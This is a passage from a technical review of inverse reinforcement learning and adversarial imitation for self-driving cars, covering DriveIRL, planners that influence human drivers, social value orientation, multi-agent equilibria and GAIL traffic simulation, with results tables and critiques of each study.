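| Wu and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 minutes |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 30 hours |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1 hour |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 minutes |

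The saving in time is the clearest result. Wu and colleagues generate their samples once, in about a minute, whereas the single-trajectory method solves an optimisation problem for every recording after each change in the weights. Accuracy differs little from the Laplace method's for free driving in a familiar place. Guided cost learning did badly partly because it had to learn its own features from very few recordings, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Its result therefore supports using hand-chosen features when data are scarce, but gives little evidence about its sampling method.

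### One set of weights for each driver

Drivers differ in how much they care about speed, comfort and distance. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much learning separate weights for each driver improves a model. They used the NGSIM recordings of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101, which contain the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles, sampled ten times a second.

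For every five-second scene, they generated about 30 candidate trajectories by combining up to 11 final speeds with staying in lane or moving one lane left or right. Besides speed, acceleration and jerk, the features included the risk from the cars in front and behind. The risk from the car in front is e^(−h), where h is the number of seconds the driver would need to reach that car's current position. Another feature was the total braking a manoeuvre would force on other drivers.

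That last feature requires predicting how other drivers will react. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, surrounding cars follow their recorded paths until a candidate trajectory brings the driver's car too close to them. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following another car, then controls their braking.

The researchers selected 100 vehicles and trained a model on 35 scenes from each, keeping 15 for testing. They compared the final positions of the model's three most likely candidates with the driver's actual position after five seconds, and recorded the distance to the closest one.

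| Model | Mean error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Personal weights | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| IDM with a standard lane-change rule | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

These differences probably overstate the advantage of both kinds of learned weights. The learned models are scored on the best of three predictions, while the last two models make only one each. Each vehicle also spent only 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch, so its 50 five-second scenes must overlap. With a random split, part of each test scene was usually in the personal model's training data. This overlap had less chance to help the shared model, which was trained on 150 scenes from 20 vehicles.

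Simulating the reactions of other drivers slightly worsened the models' fit to the training scenes but improved their predictions on test scenes. Without those reactions, the mean error rose from 2.07 to 2.15 metres for personal weights and from 2.68 to 3.17 metres for shared ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that if other cars never brake, many reasonable lane changes appear to end in crashes, which distorts the estimate of the partition function.

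The test also gave the models the recorded future movements of the surrounding traffic, which a real car would not have. When the researchers replaced these with a forecast, the error with personal weights rose to 2.32 metres, while the error with shared weights hardly changed. Personal weights were still better, but part of their advantage depends on good forecasts. Evaluating one set of candidates took about 30 seconds, although Huang and colleagues had not tried to make the program run in real time.

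### Cost maps from laser scans

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) used a neural network to learn the features. Their vehicle was a modified golf cart, driven on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. Over a year, 13 people drove it for more than 120 kilometres, and the researchers extracted over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each from the recordings.

The network receives a 25-by-25-metre map divided into 10,000 cells. Each cell contains the average height of its laser points, the variation in their height, and whether the cell was visible to the laser. The network outputs a cost for every cell. Since the state is only a position on this map, Wulfmeier and colleagues could solve the forward problem over all the cells during training without sampling candidates. They left moving obstacles and the choice of speed to a later stage of the planner.

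The baseline was the carefully hand-written cost map that the researchers' vehicles already used. It treated large variations in height as obstacles and widened every obstacle by the size of the vehicle. The learned map predicted paths closer to the human ones, with a distance of 0.200 on a standard measure, compared with 0.284 for the hand-written map. The hand-written map rejected every path in a set of artificial paths that led to collisions, and the researchers set the learned map's threshold so that it did the same. At that threshold, the learned map rejected 21% of the paths that people had driven, compared with 44% for the hand-written map.

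The learned map also worked better with a misaligned sensor. When one laser scanner was out of line by as little as 1°, distant flat ground could look like an obstacle. The hand-written map then rejected 97% of the human paths, while the learned map rejected 53%. People had driven over such ground often enough for the network to learn that it was passable. A planner would still have trouble getting around with a map that rejects about half of all good paths.

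Training corrects the costs only where people drove or where the planner expected them to drive, so the map was less reliable elsewhere. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, therefore first trained the network to reproduce a hand-written cost map, which has a value for every cell, and then refined it with IRL. This reduced the distance from human paths from 0.218 to 0.182 and produced fewer false obstacles. In the examples they show, the refined network marked slopes as passable and stairs as impassable, whereas a simple limit on height differences can get both wrong. The network still tended to rate terrain more than 13 metres away as impassable, because the demonstrations ended at about that distance.

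### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions affect the situations it faces next. Phan-Minh and colleagues, at the self-driving company Motional, ran such tests on a planner called DriveIRL before taking it onto public roads. Their data consisted of 182,032 scenes from central Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, for a total of about 556 hours. They used three fifths of it for training.

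DriveIRL usually generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. Each combines a constant acceleration, between −5 m/s² (hard braking) and 1.5 m/s², with a path that returns to the lane centre. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters turns six groups of hand-chosen features into scores and sums the scores using learned weights. The features cover the time to a possible collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, jerk, sideways acceleration, the speed limit and consistency with the car's recent motion.

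A separate safety filter removes dangerous candidates before the network scores them. It checks what would happen if the car followed the candidate for one second and then braked firmly, while every other vehicle braked even harder. The gap to the vehicle ahead must stay at least 1.5 metres throughout. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, DriveIRL may hold its speed for the next second only if the gap is at least about 35 metres.

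Each simulated test lasted ten seconds, and the planner updated the car's plan every 0.2 seconds. The table gives the results for 3,000 test scenes. The human drivers scored 1.000 for safety, 0.984 for comfort and 1.000 for progress.

| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Distance from human | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.20 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
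| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.35 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| IDM | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.48 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| Constant speed in lane | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 3.96 | 0.161 | 0.166 |

DriveIRL stayed much closer to the human drives than IDM did, and it was somewhat safer. IDM was more comfortable and made at least as much progress. The filter reduced tailgating by about two thirds but also slightly reduced comfort and progress. Other vehicles in this simulation replayed their recorded movements and didn't react, so a car behind could hit DriveIRL when a real driver would have braked. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore regard the safety scores as lower bounds. They also regard the comfort scores as lower bounds, because the simulator moved the car exactly along its planned path and could exaggerate jerk.

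The tests also show why similarity to human driving is a poor substitute for measuring safety. During training, the researchers randomly shifted the car's starting position so that the planner would learn to recover from errors. Without these shifts, the planner's average distance from the human drives was almost the same (2.289 rather than 2.290), but its tailgating rate rose from 0.015 to 0.055.

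### On the Las Vegas Strip

Motional then drove DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over. The planner dealt with heavy traffic, cars cutting in, and hotel pickup and drop-off areas. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe it as the first IRL-based planner to drive a car in dense urban traffic.

Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The operator took over in areas where the test rules required it, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. These distances are too short to show that the filter made the difference. At a rate of two takeovers for undesired behaviour in 8.8 miles, a drive of 6.9 miles would have none about one time in five by chance.

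The drives show that a learned cost can work in real traffic, where other people react and sensor readings contain errors. Estimating an accident rate would take vastly more driving. The task was also limited. Because the researchers had removed lane changes from the data, the network mainly learned how fast to go and how much room to leave, while the hand-written generator kept the car close to its lane.

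### What engineers still write by hand

Recordings of competent drivers contain few or no crashes, so they provide little evidence about how bad a crash is. Any sufficiently large penalty fits the recordings equally well. Huang and colleagues therefore fixed the collision weight at −10 by hand and found that this predicted behaviour better than learning the weight did.

Wu and colleagues' sampler proposes only paths without collisions. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 so that they could compare the weights fairly. In merging traffic, the learned weights were 1 for acceleration along the road and only 0.022 and 0.007 for the two measures of distance to the other car. The low values make sense if the sampler has already excluded the most dangerous paths, but using the same weights with a sampler that excludes fewer dangerous paths could be unsafe. Huang and colleagues similarly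 caution that their own reward, which they designed only for ranking candidates, may not work for ordinary reinforcement learning.

A written rule is also easier to check. An engineer can work out what DriveIRL's safety filter will do at any speed and gap, but cannot do the same for a neural network with tens of thousands of parameters. Hu and colleagues report that developers therefore mostly use learning for higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. A filter can still fail if its assumptions are wrong. DriveIRL's assumes, for example, that the vehicle ahead will not brake harder than 3.5 m/s², although drivers can brake harder in an emergency.

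Choosing the features by hand makes good use of limited data, but a poor choice can make the planner less safe. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the time to collision from DriveIRL's features, the collision rate in a test without the filter rose from 0.001 to 0.055. The network still had the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, but did not learn to use them to make up for the missing feature. Wulfmeier and colleagues could do without hand-chosen features because they had 25,000 demonstrations and a simpler problem, with no moving traffic.

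### Planners that learn more than the cost

Hu and colleagues reviewed 641 papers on motion planning published between January 2020 and August 2025. They recommend keeping the constrained optimisation problem and using data to improve its parts. Such a planner would adapt to the user's preferences and to changes in how the car handles, and it would adjust its settings based on its own results. They also call for certified safety checks and learned models that predict how a traffic scene will develop. Production cars have limited computing power, so every added component has to be fast.

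Recent work also addresses uncertainty in the weights. Bajgar and colleagues point out that IRL methods for real-world problems, including the planners from Volkswagen and Motional, generally produce a single estimate of the reward. In the three-candidate example, suppose the jerk weight is 1 and the recordings fit gap weights of 0.4 and 1.6 equally well. A planner that uses only the first estimate holds its speed and lets the gap shrink to 10 metres. A planner that averages the cost over both estimates brakes gently, because the average cost is 2 for gentle braking and 3 for each of the other two candidates. Their method, QVIRL, would allow such averaging, but they have tested it on driving only in a motorway simulator.

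## Inferring the rewards of other drivers

Most planners predict where the surrounding cars will go and then plan a path that stays out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this approach makes automated cars defensive and hard for other drivers to read, because it ignores how people react. A driver may hold her speed if an automated car beside her stays in its lane, and brake if it starts to move over. The automated car therefore needs a separate forecast of her behavior for each plan it might carry out, and making these forecasts requires a model of what she wants.

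Overcautious driving causes problems too. Hu and colleagues report that human drivers often hold up automated cars at intersections. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of traffic incidents in California which found that in 57% of crashes a human driver had rear-ended the automated car, often because the car did something the driver did not expect.

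### Planning through the driver's response

Sadigh (2017) explains the 2016 method in detail in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features: her distance from the lane centre and from the edges of the road, her speed relative to the limit, her heading, and a smooth bump around the automated car that represents the risk of collision. One person provided the demonstrations by driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The researchers fitted the weights with the maximum-entropy model and Levine and Koltun's local approximation.

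The planner considers a short sequence of its own controls, u_R, and assumes that the driver will respond with the controls that are best for her:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H).

It then chooses the u_R that maximises the car's own reward, R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)). The planner repeats this calculation after every step.

To search efficiently, the planner has to know how her response changes when its own plan changes slightly. At her best response, the derivative of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must remain zero as u_R varies. Differentiating that condition gives

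du_H*/du_R = −[ ∂²R_H/∂u_H² ]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

Suppose the car moves m metres into the driver's lane and she brakes at b m/s². She dislikes braking, but she would have to brake at 3m to keep the gap she prefers, so her reward is −b² − (3m − b)². The second derivative with respect to b is −4 and the mixed derivative is 6, so each extra metre makes her brake 1.5 m/s² harder. Let the car's reward be b − m², because her braking opens a space but straddling the lane marking is undesirable. A planner that treats b as fixed chooses m = 0 and stays in its lane. If the planner includes her response, it maximises 1.5m − m² and moves the car over by 0.75 metres to make her yield, although nobody programmed that manoeuvre, and she brakes at about 1.1 m/s².

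### Influencing ten drivers in a simulator

The researchers tested the planner on ten people, who drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only ordinary aims such as speed and avoiding collisions. In the other condition, they added a reward for affecting the driver in a particular way.

| Rewarded effect | What the planner did | Result compared with the control condition |
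|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front of her | Lower squared speed, F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving the third free | Position shifted as intended, F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More drivers crossed first, χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The effects are very unlikely to be due to chance, but these statistics do not give their size, and they come from repeated trials with only ten people. The drivers also behaved somewhat differently from the model's ideal driver. In this study, the researchers put the goal of influencing people into the reward, and only the means of doing so emerged by itself. In other simulations, however, a car that only had to reach its destination quickly also merged in front of the human-driven car.

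### When people do not respond as predicted

The planner assumes that a driver correctly foresees what the car will do over the next few seconds, chooses the best response to it, and has the same reward as the one person who supplied the demonstrations. A driver looking at her phone may do none of this. If the car merges in front of her because the planner expects her to brake, and she doesn't, they may crash. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) makes the related objection that people are not perfectly rational and that an aggressive robot car can influence how they behave.

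Sadigh replies in part that the alternative, a full game in which the driver also tries to influence the car, takes too long to solve, and that people do not solve games when they drive. She accepts that the simpler model would fail against an adversary but expects it to be good enough for everyday traffic.

The other part is to stop assuming that all drivers are alike. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, let the car estimate a driver's reward parameters, θ, while it interacts with her. It starts with a probability b(θ) for each of a few types of driver and updates these probabilities after every action she takes:

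b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ),

where x is the current state and the maximum-entropy model supplies the last term. The planner also receives a reward for reducing its uncertainty, which makes it probe the driver.

For example, suppose that a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both types hold their speed, so the planner learns nothing. If the car nudges towards her lane, an attentive driver slows down 80% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. The probability that she is attentive then rises to 80% if she slows down and falls to 20% if she doesn't.

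The researchers tested this on eight people, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. Probing identified their state more accurately than passive observation, which sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive. But the test used only two driver models, and the researchers made the distracted one by lowering the weights on collision avoidance by hand. Probing is also most dangerous with distracted drivers, the ones it is meant to detect. The planner still penalises collisions while it probes, but it calculates the penalty with a driver model that may not yet be accurate.

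*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) returns to the full game but splits the planning into two levels. A strategic game with a longer horizon estimates the value of different situations, and a detailed short-term planner uses those estimates. The method also allows for drivers who respond unpredictably.

### Yield or pass

A prediction method that does not control the car has a different problem, which is that averaging a driver's possible choices can produce one the driver would never make. Suppose a car is joining a motorway and a driver already in the lane is equally likely to yield or to pass. After five seconds, she will be 15 metres behind the merging car if she yields and 15 metres ahead if she passes. The average puts her right beside it. Levine and Koltun's approximation avoids the average but describes only the trajectories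 close to one recorded choice.

Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separate the choice d from the trajectory τ:

P(τ | history, plan) = Σ P(d | history, plan) · p(τ | d, history, plan), summed over the choices d.

The plan is the other car's future trajectory, which an automated car can supply because it plans its own motion. The driver in the lane chooses whether to yield or pass, and the merging driver chooses whether to merge in front or behind.

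The researchers first sort the recorded trajectories by choice and fit separate cost weights to each group with the local approximation, because someone who merges behind may care more about comfort and less about speed than someone who merges in front. The features include speed, acceleration, jerk, distance to other cars and a goal position that depends on the choice. For drivers who merge in front, the cost also includes a courtesy feature, which measures how much they raise the other driver's cost above its usual level. The researchers compute the other driver's cost with the weights already learned for yielding.

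A second round of maximum-entropy IRL then learns how people choose, using two features. The first is the lowest trajectory cost under each choice. The second is the angle through which the line between the two cars turns, which distinguishes going in front from going behind.

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 80 merges from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California and tested it on 54 others. They cut 2,000 short clips from the test data and scored the probabilities the model gave to the true pattern of motion and three alternatives in each clip. Lower scores are better.

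| Error | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | Hierarchical IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little probability on what happened | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive motion | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Errors about dangerous motion | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |

Hierarchical IRL had the lowest total, about 0.20 against 0.24 for the neural network, but it was the worst of the three at predicting what the driver did. Its advantage therefore depends on how heavily the score weights the other two kinds of error. Giving those errors considerable weight is reasonable for a car that must avoid both needless braking and collisions. On 20 longer test trajectories, the predicted paths were on average 0.62 metres from the real ones over three seconds, but the researchers did not report this distance for the other two methods.

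### An angle between self-interest and altruism

The courtesy feature assumes that drivers care about each other's costs. Evidence for this comes from *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, which reports that a courtesy term helps explain human driving in the NGSIM recordings. Psychologists measure such concern with a quantity called social value orientation, an angle φ that determines how a person weighs her own reward, r₁, against someone else's, r₂:

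g = cos(φ) r₁ + sin(φ) r₂.

At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so g = r₁ and the person is purely egoistic. At 45° both are about 0.71, so g = 0.71(r₁ + r₂) and she maximises the joint reward, behaviour that psychologists call prosocial. At 90° only the other person's reward counts. At −45° she is competitive and maximises her own reward minus the other person's.

Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left across an oncoming driver's path. If the oncoming driver slows down to let the car turn, she loses 1 and the waiting driver gains 3. If she keeps going, both get 0. At φ = 0°, slowing down is worth −1 to her, so she keeps going. At φ = 45°, it is worth 0.71 × (−1 + 3) ≈ 1.41, so she slows down. The two options are equally good to her when tan φ = 1/3, or φ ≈ 18°.

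A single observation therefore reveals little about the angle. If the driver lets the car turn, a learner that assumes she chooses perfectly can conclude only that her angle is above 18°. This threshold depends on the assumed rewards, and falls to about 4° if slowing down reduces her reward by only 0.2.

Schwarting and colleagues learned the rewards r₁ and r₂ from NGSIM data with IRL and estimated each driver's angle as the traffic moved. For each candidate angle, their method predicts a trajectory and compares it with the real one. The predictions come from a Nash equilibrium, in which every driver's plan is the best response to everyone else's. Sadigh's planner instead acts as a leader, and the driver responds to it. This can suit a four-way stop, where the order of arrival determines who goes first, but in many situations nobody is clearly the leader. Calculating best responses in turn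 could take too many steps, so the researchers put all the drivers' optimality conditions into one optimisation problem and solve it locally.

They tested the predictions on 92 motorway merges. The errors below are mean squared errors in position, relative to those of a method in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative squared error |
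|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with a continually updated angle | 0.753 |

Most of the 25% improvement comes from the angle, since the game alone reduces the error by only 5%. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance between the predicted and real positions falls by only about 13%.

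The estimated angles also showed that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). This may reflect their situation rather than their personality, because a driver whose lane is about to end has more reason to push in. In one merge, the driver already in the lane seemed egoistic after two seconds, more prosocial at five seconds, when she dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. The angle may therefore describe a driver's current behavior better than her personality. It can also be measured only while the cars affect each other. In a simulated merge with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was inaccurate before the interaction, converged on the true value during it and drifted away afterwards.

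### From an inferred angle to a diffusion model

The more recent *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses the angle as one input to a neural network that predicts the next five seconds of a car's path from the previous three. It first uses the maximum-entropy model to give each possible angle a probability. r₁ covers aims such as keeping to a desired speed, and r₂ covers safe gaps and considerate lane changes. The method approximates the partition function around the most likely trajectory and updates the probabilities as the car moves. A diffusion model then turns random noise into a predicted path, guided by the inferred angle, the recorded movements and the automated car's own plan.

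The table compares SocialTraj with the best of six other methods on each measure, in metres. HighD is a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Error | NGSIM, best other method | NGSIM, SocialTraj | HighD, best other method | HighD, SocialTraj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, closest predicted path | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Final distance, closest predicted path | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
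| Root-mean-square error after 1 second | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Root-mean-square error after 5 seconds | 3.33 | 2.85 | 1.75 | 1.04 |

SocialTraj was the most accurate method on every measure. The paper reports reductions of 67.7% and 85.3% in the one-second errors, relative to the method that was least accurate at one second. Compared with the next-best method, the reductions are 42% and 35%.

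Only part of the improvement comes from IRL. When the researchers fixed every driver's angle at 45°, the average error rose from 0.28 to 0.31 metres on NGSIM and from 0.24 to 0.28 on HighD, so inferring the angle reduces the error by three or four centimetres. A diffusion model given neither the angle nor the automated car's plan had much larger errors, of 0.41 and 0.37 metres. In recorded traffic, the "plan" is presumably the path the car took, which already reflects how the other driver behaved. A car on the road would have to plan before seeing the other driver's reaction.

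The inferred angles can also be hard to interpret. In one merge, the estimate for a slow driver who made room rose to about 135°, which Zhou and colleagues describe as strongly altruistic. But the cosine of 135° is −0.71, so the formula implies that she wanted to make herself worse off. More likely, the angle compensates for something missing from the two reward functions. If so, it can still improve predictions, but it doesn't measure her concern for others.

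### When several drivers optimise at once

An IRL method for one driver assumes that her policy is the best available. When several drivers respond to one another, the corresponding assumption is that their policies form a Nash equilibrium:

V_i(π_i, π_others) ≥ V_i(π_i′, π_others), for every driver i and every alternative policy π_i′.

At an equilibrium, no driver can do better by changing her own policy alone, but all of them might do better if they changed together. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the feasible reward set to this case and shows that different equilibria can have different values, whereas a single driver's optimal policies all have the same value. The definition does not determine which equilibrium the learner will observe.

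Suppose that driver A wants to merge in front of driver B. The table gives A's reward, then B's.

| | B opens a gap | B holds her speed |
|---|---|---|
| A merges | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| A stays in lane | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

One equilibrium is for A to merge while B opens a gap. The other is for A to stay in lane while B holds her speed, because merging without a gap would cause a crash, and opening a gap that A doesn't use would only slow B down. Both drivers prefer the first equilibrium, but they can get stuck in the second.

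If a learner sees only the second outcome, it can infer that A prefers staying to merging without a gap, and that B prefers holding her speed to opening a gap that A does not use. The recordings don't show how much either driver would value A merging into an open gap. A's reward for that could be 3, 300 or −300, and the observed behaviour would still be an equilibrium. If the learner instead assumed that the two drivers had jointly chosen the outcome with the highest total reward, it would wrongly conclude that merging into a gap gives them no more total reward than staying apart. Assuming only an equilibrium avoids this mistake, but more reward functions then fit the recordings.

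Knowing every reward in the table would not be enough to predict which equilibrium the drivers will reach. Sadigh's leader-follower model settles the question by assuming that the automated car commits first. With the car in A's place, the planner predicts that B will open a gap, since a reward of 1 is better than −10, so the car merges. But if B has not noticed the car, or expects it to back down, she holds her speed and the two collide.

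## Training driving policies in simulation with learned rewards

The motion planners described so far search for a good trajectory while the car is moving. A driving policy avoids this search by using a neural network, trained in advance, to map each observation directly to steering and acceleration. Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train such a policy, but a cloned policy that predicts the next action well can still leave the road within seconds.

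### Why cloned driving drifts

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) describes how small steering errors compound. An error takes the car slightly towards the edge of the road. Human drivers are rarely there, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do, and the network's next prediction is worse. The car moves further out, until nothing in the recordings resembles its situation.

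Suppose that a cloned policy takes ten steps per second and makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps in familiar situations. If it recovers from each mistake at once, a ten-second drive contains 0.1 bad steps on average. If every step after the first mistake is also bad, the average is about 5. For a 20-second drive, the averages are 0.2 and 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors when the policy doesn't recover. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that this quadratic growth is the worst case for most cloning methods, and that adversarial imitation reduces it to linear growth but requires a simulator.

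The simulator makes closed-loop training possible, in which the policy drives during training, encounters the results of its own errors and can learn to correct them. The recordings don't show what a human would do in those situations, but a reward can score any state, including one at the edge of the road. In most of this research the reward comes from a classifier, as in GAIL. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put such adversarial methods in a separate category from IRL, which is reasonable because only the policy is useful after training.

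### Adversarial imitation on motorway recordings

Kuefler and colleagues trained GAIL policies on the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101 and Interstate 80, which cover 45 minutes of traffic on each road. The network received 51 numbers as input. Forty came from 20 simulated laser beams, each measuring the distance and relative speed of the first vehicle it hit within 100 metres. Eight described the car and its position in the lane, and three indicated whether it had collided, left the road or started going backwards. The researchers left out the car's previous action because networks that received it relied on it too heavily.

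Each simulated drive lasted up to 100 steps, or ten seconds, and ended early if one of those three things happened. The other cars replayed their recorded movements but braked when they were about to hit the policy's car from behind.

The researchers simulated 1,000 scenes 20 times each and measured how far the car was from its recorded position over the first five seconds. Behaviour cloning was more accurate than GAIL for about two seconds, but then its errors accumulated, while GAIL's trajectories stayed more stable. GAIL had the lowest collision and off-road rates of the learned models, considerably lower than those of similar cloned networks. Apart from a rule-based controller, only the GAIL policies could stay on the road for long stretches. They also came closest to the human rate of lane changes.

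The collision rates are less reliable than these comparisons. The rule-based controller should never cause a collision, yet it had about as many as the better GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the replayed traffic caused these collisions, since it could not fully react when the car left its recorded path. On straight stretches, the GAIL policy also kept switching between slight left and slight right turns where a human would hold the wheel still, a flaw that position errors hardly reveal.

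### One policy for a hundred cars

Kuefler and colleagues wanted realistic simulated drivers for testing automated cars. The traffic in such a test must respond to other cars, so the learned policy has to drive the surrounding cars too. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, found that a policy trained on one car at a time performs poorly when it controls many cars at once. During training, the neighbouring cars behaved like the recorded humans, but when the policy drives them, they make its small errors. Each car therefore meets unfamiliar situations even if it has made no mistake itself, and one car's error can disrupt the cars around it.

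Their solution was to train all the cars together. Every car runs a copy of the same network on its own observations, and each update uses the experience of all the cars. Training starts with a few cars, adds ten every 200 rounds and finishes with 100. The method assumes that all drivers have the same reward and that this reward doesn't depend on what the others do, which the researchers acknowledge is not true of real traffic.

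In 20-second tests with 100 simulated cars, the jointly trained policy stayed closer to the recordings than the single-car policy, especially towards the end. It also caused fewer collisions, left the road less and braked hard less often. As the number of simulated cars rose, the single-car policy deteriorated rapidly and the joint policy much more slowly.

Sharing one network still tends to produce an average driver. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes a test on an oval track with four kinds of simulated driver, including tailgaters and speeders. GAIL preserved the differences between them for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average style. A modified version, which infers a driver's style from a short clip of their driving and then continues in that style, had the lowest errors over most of a 30-second drive. Another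 model also inferred the style but trained without a simulator. It kept to roughly the right speed, but its errors accumulated until it ran off the road.

### Adding penalties for crashes

A classifier measures how easily behaviour can be recognised as artificial, not how harmful it is. With GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), a step that the classifier cannot distinguish from human driving earns 0.69, and one that is certainly artificial earns 0. A collision therefore reduces the reward by at most 0.69 per step, and an equally recognisable twitch of the steering wheel reduces it by the same amount. Ending the drive at a collision increases the penalty because the policy loses its later rewards, but it loses the same rewards if it ends the drive by rolling backwards.

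In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reward Augmented Imitation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) added hand-written penalties to the learned reward. The penalty is R for a collision or for driving off the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². If several of these happen at once, only the largest penalty counts. In a second version, the off-road penalty rises gradually over the last half metre before the edge of the road, and the braking penalty rises gradually between 2 and 3 m/s². After trying values of R up to 5,000, the researchers used 2,000 for the fixed penalties and 1,000 for the gradual ones.

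They trained on 15 minutes of Highway 101 traffic and tested on the following 30 minutes, again with 100 simulated cars. The penalties reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking, as intended. The cars' positions, lane changes, speeds and following gaps also came closer to those of human drivers, which is more informative because no penalty referred to them. The gradual penalties gave the smallest position errors.

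The penalties can make simulated traffic less realistic. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if real drivers sometimes do what the penalties forbid, an ideal learner under a strict ban can't reproduce that behaviour. Real drivers do sometimes brake hard, and an automated car needs practice with such drivers. Kuefler and colleagues' policy braked hard too rarely even without a penalty.

### Waymo's 100,000 miles

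Bronstein and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo extended adversarial imitation from motorways to dense city traffic, using 10 million ten-second recordings from San Francisco that represent over 100,000 miles of driving. *Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a controller that learned from only 36 minutes, or 8 kilometres, of driving in the CARLA simulator.

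In the Waymo method, a search over a map of lanes finds a route, and a neural network then drives along it. The method is "model-based" because training uses the derivatives of the simulator's equations to calculate how a small change in an action would alter the classifier's output several steps later. Ordinary GAIL has to estimate this from many noisy trials. Of the objectives tested, a mixture of the adversarial objective and behaviour cloning worked best.

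A test drive succeeded if the car followed its route without colliding or leaving the road. The first test used 82,198 recordings and gave the policy the same route as the original driver. The second used 18,593 recordings in which another route was possible, and gave the policy that route instead. In both tests, other road users replayed their recorded movements.

| Policy | Success, original route | Collisions, original route | Success, new route | Collisions, new route |
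|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 94.18% | 4.60% | 80.34% | 11.09% |
| Adversarial imitation | 97.45% | 1.20% | 88.11% | 4.78% |
| Both | 98.22% | 0.77% | 89.65% | 4.41% |
| Recorded drives | 98.62% | 0.05% | – | – |

The combined policy reached 99.6% of the recorded drivers' success rate, but its collision rate was about 15 times theirs. Comparing success rates makes the policy look safer than it was because most of the drivers' failures were departures from the planned route, which are usually harmless.

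Some of the collisions on new routes happened because the other road users were replayed and could not react. In a further test on 4,406 crowded scenes, the researchers let the eight nearest road users react, using a policy trained by a similar method. The combined policy's collision rate on new routes fell from 14.09% to 7.27%, and the cloned policy's fell from 32.29% to 17.22%. Replayed traffic therefore caused up to half of the collisions, but even with reactive traffic the cloned policy collided more than twice as often as the combined policy.

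To find difficult scenes, the researchers trained a separate network to predict which recordings would lead to a collision or near miss in simulation. All the policies did worse on these scenes, where the gap between cloning and the better-performing adversarial methods was largest.

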